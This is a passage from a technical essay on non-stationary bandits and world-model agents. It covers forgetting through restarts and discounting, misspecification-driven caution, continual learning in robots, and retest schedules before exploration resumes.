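where A is the number of actions, T is the horizon, k is one more than the number of alarms so far, and α₀ is a constant that Besson and colleagues set to 1 in their main experiments. With 5 actions and 10,000 rounds, the share is 6.8% at the start. The agent takes each action once in every 73 rounds, for about 685 forced rounds in total if no alarm sounds. After the first alarm the share rises to 9.6%, and after the fourth to 15%, because a world that has changed often will probably change again.

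Ordinary optimism also returns to neglected actions, but too rarely. Besson and colleagues cite a proof by Garivier and Moulines that an algorithm with very low regret in a stable world must have high regret in some world that changes at most twice. To keep its regret that low in the stable world, the algorithm must rarely take the weaker actions, so it will be slow to notice if one of them becomes the best.

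Even with forced exploration, an agent can take a long time to detect that an action has improved. Suppose an action succeeded 30% of the time over 40 trials and now succeeds 80% of the time. With a false-alarm setting of 0.01, the test needs about 45 new results to detect the change. Collecting them from forced rounds alone takes about 3,300 rounds, a third of the horizon. It usually takes less time because each good result raises the agent's estimate of the action, which makes the agent more likely to choose it outside forced rounds.

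Some worlds don't need forced exploration. If all the actions change at the same moment, the agent will see the change in whichever action it is taking, and a global restart will make it relearn all of them. If rewards can only fall, a neglected action can't have become better. Yahoo news articles mostly lose readers as they age, and Seznec and colleagues built nine simulated games from clicks on them. Besson and colleagues report that GLR-klUCB with no forced exploration was among the best algorithms in all nine.

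Local restarts keep more data than global ones. If the agent has 100 results for each of five actions and one action changes, a local restart discards 100 results and a global restart discards 500. But if all five actions change, an agent using local restarts keeps relying on old results for each action until that action's own alarm goes off. In the experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

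The guarantee for GLR-klUCB requires changes to be large and far apart, which in the two main test problems would have required horizons much longer than 100,000 rounds. The algorithm did well at shorter horizons anyway. In the problem where one action changed at a time, it detected only two or three of the four changes, which suggests that some changes matter little. By contrast, Gerogiannis and colleagues showed that MASTER's change-detection test cannot trigger within a billion steps.

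Restarting doesn't help when the form of the model is wrong. If the pricing firm with two wrong demand models erased its beliefs, it would begin again with the same two models, and a detector would soon raise the same alarm.

### Discounting old results

An agent can also forget continuously, without waiting for an alarm. It can use only a window of its most recent results, like the robot that used only its last 30 trips, or it can multiply the weight of every past result by a factor just below 1 in each round. In their comparison, Besson and colleagues set the window and the factor according to the expected number of changes. For 10,000 rounds and four changes, the window is 304 rounds and the factor is 0.995, which halves a result's weight every 138 rounds.

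Exploration then resumes automatically. If an action has 50 recent trials and the agent doesn't try it for 400 rounds, those trials count as only 6.7. A bonus of the form c/√N therefore more than doubles, and eventually the agent tries the action again. The Dyna-Q+ bonus has a similar effect but doesn't change the old estimates.

Discounting old observations makes the agent's estimates less precise. With a discount factor of 0.995, its estimate for an action that succeeds half the time has a standard error of at least 0.025, however long it runs. It will keep switching between actions whose average rewards differ by less than that, and it will keep trying bad actions even if the world never changes.

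Discounting also erases the agent's reasons for caution. If the robot fell down a flight of steps at the end of the lane and survived, the record of the fall would fade at the same rate as any other result, and the robot would eventually go back even though nothing had been repaired. This is harmless in a bandit problem, but where mistakes can be permanent, it leads to the repeated attempts that Cohen, Catt and Hutter warned about. Records of serious failures should therefore be exempt from discounting.

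Besson and colleagues compared all these methods. The first two columns give regret over 100,000 rounds with three actions and four changes, and the third gives average regret over many random problems with 20,000 rounds, five actions and up to six changes.

| Method | One action changes at a time | All actions change together | Random problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting (klUCB) | 4,769 | 2,425 | 515 |
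| Discounting | 1,731 | 1,787 | 1,022 |
| Sliding window | 1,269 | 1,258 | 826 |
| GLR-klUCB, local restarts | 1,403 | 1,058 | 691 |
| GLR-klUCB, global restarts | 1,420 | 989 | 611 |
| Restarts at the true dates of change | 114 | 127 | not given |

Forgetting was much better than remembering everything in the first two problems, although even the best method lost about eight times as much as an agent that knew when the changes happened. In the random problems, the agent that never forgot beat every method that did. Besson and colleagues suggest that in some of these problems the best action never changed, so the other agents lost more by exploring when they didn't need to.

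With global restarts, reducing forced exploration to a tenth of its usual rate cut regret in the random problems from 611 to 252, about half that of the agent that never forgot. With 5 actions and 10,000 rounds, the reduced rate means one forced trial of each action about every 740 rounds. A small number of regular retests can therefore be much better than either none or the number the theory suggests.

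### Caution that weakens as the model explains more

Both restarting and discounting assume that the repaired or refreshed model can be right. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that suspects all of its models are too simple. The worse those models explain its past data, the more cautious the agent becomes.

The agent evaluates an action as if an opponent could shift the probabilities of the outcomes against it. The opponent pays a penalty for moving them away from the model's prediction. For a prediction q, the action's value is

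min over p of [ E_p(reward) + kl(p, q)/λ ]

and the agent averages this over its models, weighted by how much it believes each one. The number λ measures the agent's concern. At zero, the opponent can't afford to move anything, and the agent simply uses the expected reward. As λ grows, the value approaches the worst outcome that the model allows.

Take the robot's lane, which earns 28 points when clear and 8 when crowded, and suppose its only model gives crowding a probability of 20%. The lane's value is then:

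| λ | Value of the lane |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 |
| 0.05 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 9.6 |

The canal always earns 20, so the robot takes the lane only if λ is below about 0.095.

Lanzani's central rule sets the concern from the record:

λ = LLR / (c t)

LLR is the logarithm of the ratio between the record's probability under the best unrestricted description and its probability under the agent's best model. The agent's concern is LLR divided by t, the number of decisions so far, and by a constant c. A smaller c makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the lane was crowded on five of ten trips. Each trip then adds 0.223 to LLR on average, so LLR is 2.23. With c = 1, the concern is 0.223, the lane's value drops to 15, and the robot goes back to the canal.

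The canal trips match the model perfectly, so they add nothing to LLR, but they increase t. After 14 of them the concern is 2.23/24, or 0.093, and the robot takes the lane again, even though its model of the lane hasn't improved. Lanzani's agent can thus lose its caution by avoiding the situations that made it cautious.

Lanzani finds the same cycle in general. If the share of time the agent gives to each action settles, it settles where concern that the model may be wrong leaves the agent indifferent between the actions. If the lane is actually crowded half the time, the robot takes it on about 43% of days. It earns 19.15 points a day on average, compared with 18 if it trusted its model and 20 if it kept to the canal. With c = 0.5, it would take the lane on 21% of days.

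Lanzani applies this to central banks. A conservative policy produces results that the bank's model explains well, so the bank grows confident in the model and tries an aggressive policy. The aggressive policy makes inflation more variable than the model allows, and the bank returns to the conservative one. This fits the monetary policy cycles that the economist Thomas Sargent has documented. The bank ends up almost indifferent between the two policies, so it has little incentive to work out how to break the cycle.

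The speed at which caution responds to evidence also determines where an agent ends up if it does settle on one action. Lanzani's results for a model that cannot fully explain that action's outcomes are:

- An agent whose concern shrinks relative to the average LLR ends up acting as if its best-fitting model were true.
- An agent that divides LLR by √t instead of t ends up preparing for the worst outcome its models allow, because small failures keep adding to its concern.
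- An agent that uses the rule above keeps a moderate level of caution that matches how badly its best model fits.

He proves that, for a suitable c, an agent using the rule above earns on average nearly as much as the best guaranteed reward, and does nearly as well as possible if its model is almost right. Both results apply to problems where the data identify one best model whatever the agent does. Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding lack one of these properties in some problems. An ordinary Bayesian agent can earn well below the best guaranteed reward. In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only 90% and 40%. It settles on 40%, the closer of the two, and bets on tails forever, losing an average of 0.2 per toss when it could have lost nothing by not betting.

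The identification condition excludes typical bandit problems, where the models that best fit one action may make different predictions about another. Concern also doesn't help with a hidden error, because it falls to zero if the agent's models perfectly explain the results of its usual action, as they would for the seller who always charges 5.

If the robot averaged the misfit over lane trips only, its concern about the lane would stay at 0.223 no matter how often it used the canal. It would then return to the lane only after a repair or for a deliberate test.

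### Learning that switches on and off

Robots that learn while they work need a signal to start learning and another to stop. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) add both signals to their earlier DreamerV3 monitor in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. If the error in predicting either the measurements or the reward is more than three standard deviations from its running average, the robot starts training its world model and policy on new data. It doesn't reuse data from before the alarm, because that data may no longer describe the world accurately.

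Learning ends when several measures have levelled off together:

- the reward and the two prediction errors
- the world model's training loss
- the policy's estimate of how much it can still improve
- the error in its estimates of long-term reward

No single measure is enough to tell when training is finished. A policy that trains inside the world model can look finished when the model doesn't yet include the harder situations, and the model can look finished just before the policy starts exploring somewhere new. If the measures never settle, the system abandons the attempt.

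In a simulation of the four-legged robot ANYmal, Domberg and Schildbach cut the speed of the three motors in one leg to a third. The robot tripped and sometimes fell. On average over nine runs, it took about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, to walk steadily again. The longest run continued learning for 17,000 steps after the fault, and in a separate failed run the measures never settled. They also moved a controller from simulation to a one-tenth-scale model car. The car drove jerkily and crashed into walls, and needed about eight minutes to become stable. Training ended after roughly 40,000 steps, when the car's reward matched the simulation's.

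The robot keeps moving and exploring during the repair instead of falling back on known behaviour, and it makes its mistakes in the real world. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it stops, which is often unacceptable. They therefore suggest combining their method with safety constraints or a supervising controller.

An agent with no fallback has one advantage. The car had to keep driving in the conditions that had confused it, so a drop in its errors was good evidence that it had repaired its model. But such an agent can still learn to avoid those conditions. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels, which made it slip on corners and lowered its reward by about 20%. The errors soon fell back, partly because the car learned to drive more slowly and stopped slipping. Slowing down was sensible while the wheels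 were slippery, but if somebody then removed the socks, the slow car might see nothing unusual and might not learn that it could speed up again.

As in their earlier work, the average prediction error hid a change that was clear in a single measurement, here the car's rate of turning. The drop in reward was a better start signal.

### Hypotheses that can reopen

*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats resumption as a separate question for each idea. Its system, BeliefWeaver, guides a language-model agent that solves programming tasks in a command-line terminal. When the work goes wrong, a model proposes hypotheses about the cause. In one example, a function should return 2 for an input of 2, and the hypothesis is that the function adds one too many.

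Before the agent acts on a hypothesis, BeliefWeaver checks it by running a short diagnostic command, such as one that prints the function's output, in a temporary copy of the working environment. If the result is 3, the hypothesis is consistent with the evidence and the agent may try the repair, but a result of 2 contradicts the hypothesis.

Each hypothesis starts with a belief of 0.5, or even odds. Evidence multiplies the odds by fixed factors:

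| Event | Factor | Belief after one such event |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnostic contradicts the hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| An attempted repair fails | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The repair targets a part that an earlier attempt changed | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A related hypothesis fails, and this one is untried | 3 | 0.75 |

The last row makes the agent explore near its failures. If a repair fails, a narrower version of the same idea moves ahead of unrelated ideas on the list. The system also restores the last good version of the files but keeps the evidence, so the agent doesn't forget the result and repeat the attempt.

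Belief doesn't drift back towards 0.5 with time, so the agent can't regain confidence in a hypothesis by ignoring it. A contradiction stops counting only when new evidence replaces it. If a later diagnostic gives a consistent result, the factor of 0.2 no longer applies. The system can reopen a hypothesis when its estimated prospects have improved by at least 0.05, so tiny changes don't bring it back. After two attempts without improvement, the agent stops following hypotheses and continues the task in its usual way.

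Wu and colleagues tested BeliefWeaver on 113 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average score rose from 48.6% to 53.7%, and the agent took 13% fewer steps. Saving good versions and restoring them after failures accounted for 2.9 of the 5.1 points. Adding diagnostics lowered the score by 1.7 points. Then adding the beliefs together with the rule that only consistent hypotheses may proceed raised it by 3.9, but the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes. The full system also made about 33 extra model calls per task, compared with nine or fewer for the simpler versions.

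The method depends on the temporary copies and on being able to undo a failed repair. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work where feedback is sparse or mistakes can't be reliably undone. A robot can't try a staircase in a temporary copy unless it has a good simulation, and the simulation may contain the same error as the robot's world model.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming

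If the same threshold stops and restarts exploration, an agent whose mismatch rate is near it will keep switching between exploring and stopping. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the running mismatch rate from the start of this section is at 0.29. One wrong prediction raises the rate to 0.36, and the agent stops. Two correct predictions lower it to 0.29, and the agent starts exploring again.

A thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. If the agent stops exploring above 0.3 and resumes only below 0.1, it needs 13 correct predictions after the same alarm before it resumes. Domberg and Schildbach go further and use different kinds of evidence to start and finish learning. A single large error starts it, and stable measures over a long period finish it.

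Two thresholds keep an agent from switching rapidly between stopping and resuming exploration, but the agent can still satisfy the lower one by avoiding the situations that contradicted its model. The same problem arises when a safety controller has to hand a robot back to its usual controller. The safety controller steers the robot into easy conditions, where the usual controller's model works well, so the reason for the switch seems to be gone.

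The safety filter that Cao and Bansal tested on a simulated car shows how exploration can resume after contradictions fade. Its safety margin shrinks with every accurate prediction, so it narrows again once the car has left a slippery patch, even though the world model is still just as wrong about the patch.

This may not matter for that car, because the filter could steer it away in time on the next visit too. It is tolerable for contradictions to fade because the agent avoids the situations that produced them, as long as the alarm reliably comes before the damage. If an accident could happen without warning, the agent should pass a retest before it gets control back.

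### Retesting before exploring widely

A retest is a small test of the kind described in the previous section, run in the disputed region with its own budget. It needs far fewer trials if the designers have a specific alternative in mind. Suppose the old model of the lane said that stalls crowd it on 70% of days, and the repaired one says 20%. If the repaired model is right, each trip's outcome will be, on average, about 1.7 times as probable under it as under the old model, and about six trips will favour it by 20 to 1. The 30 clean retests are for cases where nobody knows what the remaining error would look like.

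The number of retests needed depends on how large the loss from a mistake would be, and the break-even rule for stopping can be used to work it out. Under that rule, the agent could run the trial worth 2.12 points only when the odds that its model was wrong were below 2.12/L, where L is the loss if the model is wrong.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the designers think a repair has a 50% chance of having failed. They also think a failed repair would give wrong predictions in the disputed region 30% of the time, and a successful one never would. Each retest with a correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the repair failed by 0.7. If a failed repair gave wrong predictions only 10% of the time, each such retest would multiply the odds by 0.9.

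| Loss if the model is still wrong (L) | Highest acceptable chance that it is wrong | Clean retests if errors show 30% of the time | Clean retests if errors show 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 17% | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 11 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 18 | 59 |

The agent can immediately resume actions that can only waste a step, because those need no retests. It can resume riskier actions in order of possible loss as more retests find no errors. The number of retests needed depends as much on how often the designers assume an error would show as on the possible loss. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds six or seven retests if they assume the higher rate and about 22 if they assume the lower one.

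The schedule works only if a retest is much less dangerous than the exploration it is meant to permit. If the disputed region contains steps that could destroy the robot, the robot could fall on any of the 18 trips. The designers would need a safer way to gather evidence, such as having a person walk the lane with a camera, or moving the robot slowly up to the point where the predictions first failed.

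An agent's situation can also change how much risk is acceptable. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If the inspection robot damages a joint, it can stop adapting as soon as it can reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because further experiments could make the damage worse. A stuck rover has nobody to help it, so it has to keep trying even if that strains its parts, or it will remain stuck forever.

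If the model keeps failing in the same region after each repair, the agent should be slower to resume exploring each time. For example, the designers could require 30 clean retests after the first failure, 60 after the second and 120 after the third. GLR-klUCB does the reverse and explores more after every alarm, which suits a world that keeps changing and a model that can learn each new state. If alarms recur in a world that otherwise seems stable, the model more likely has the wrong form.
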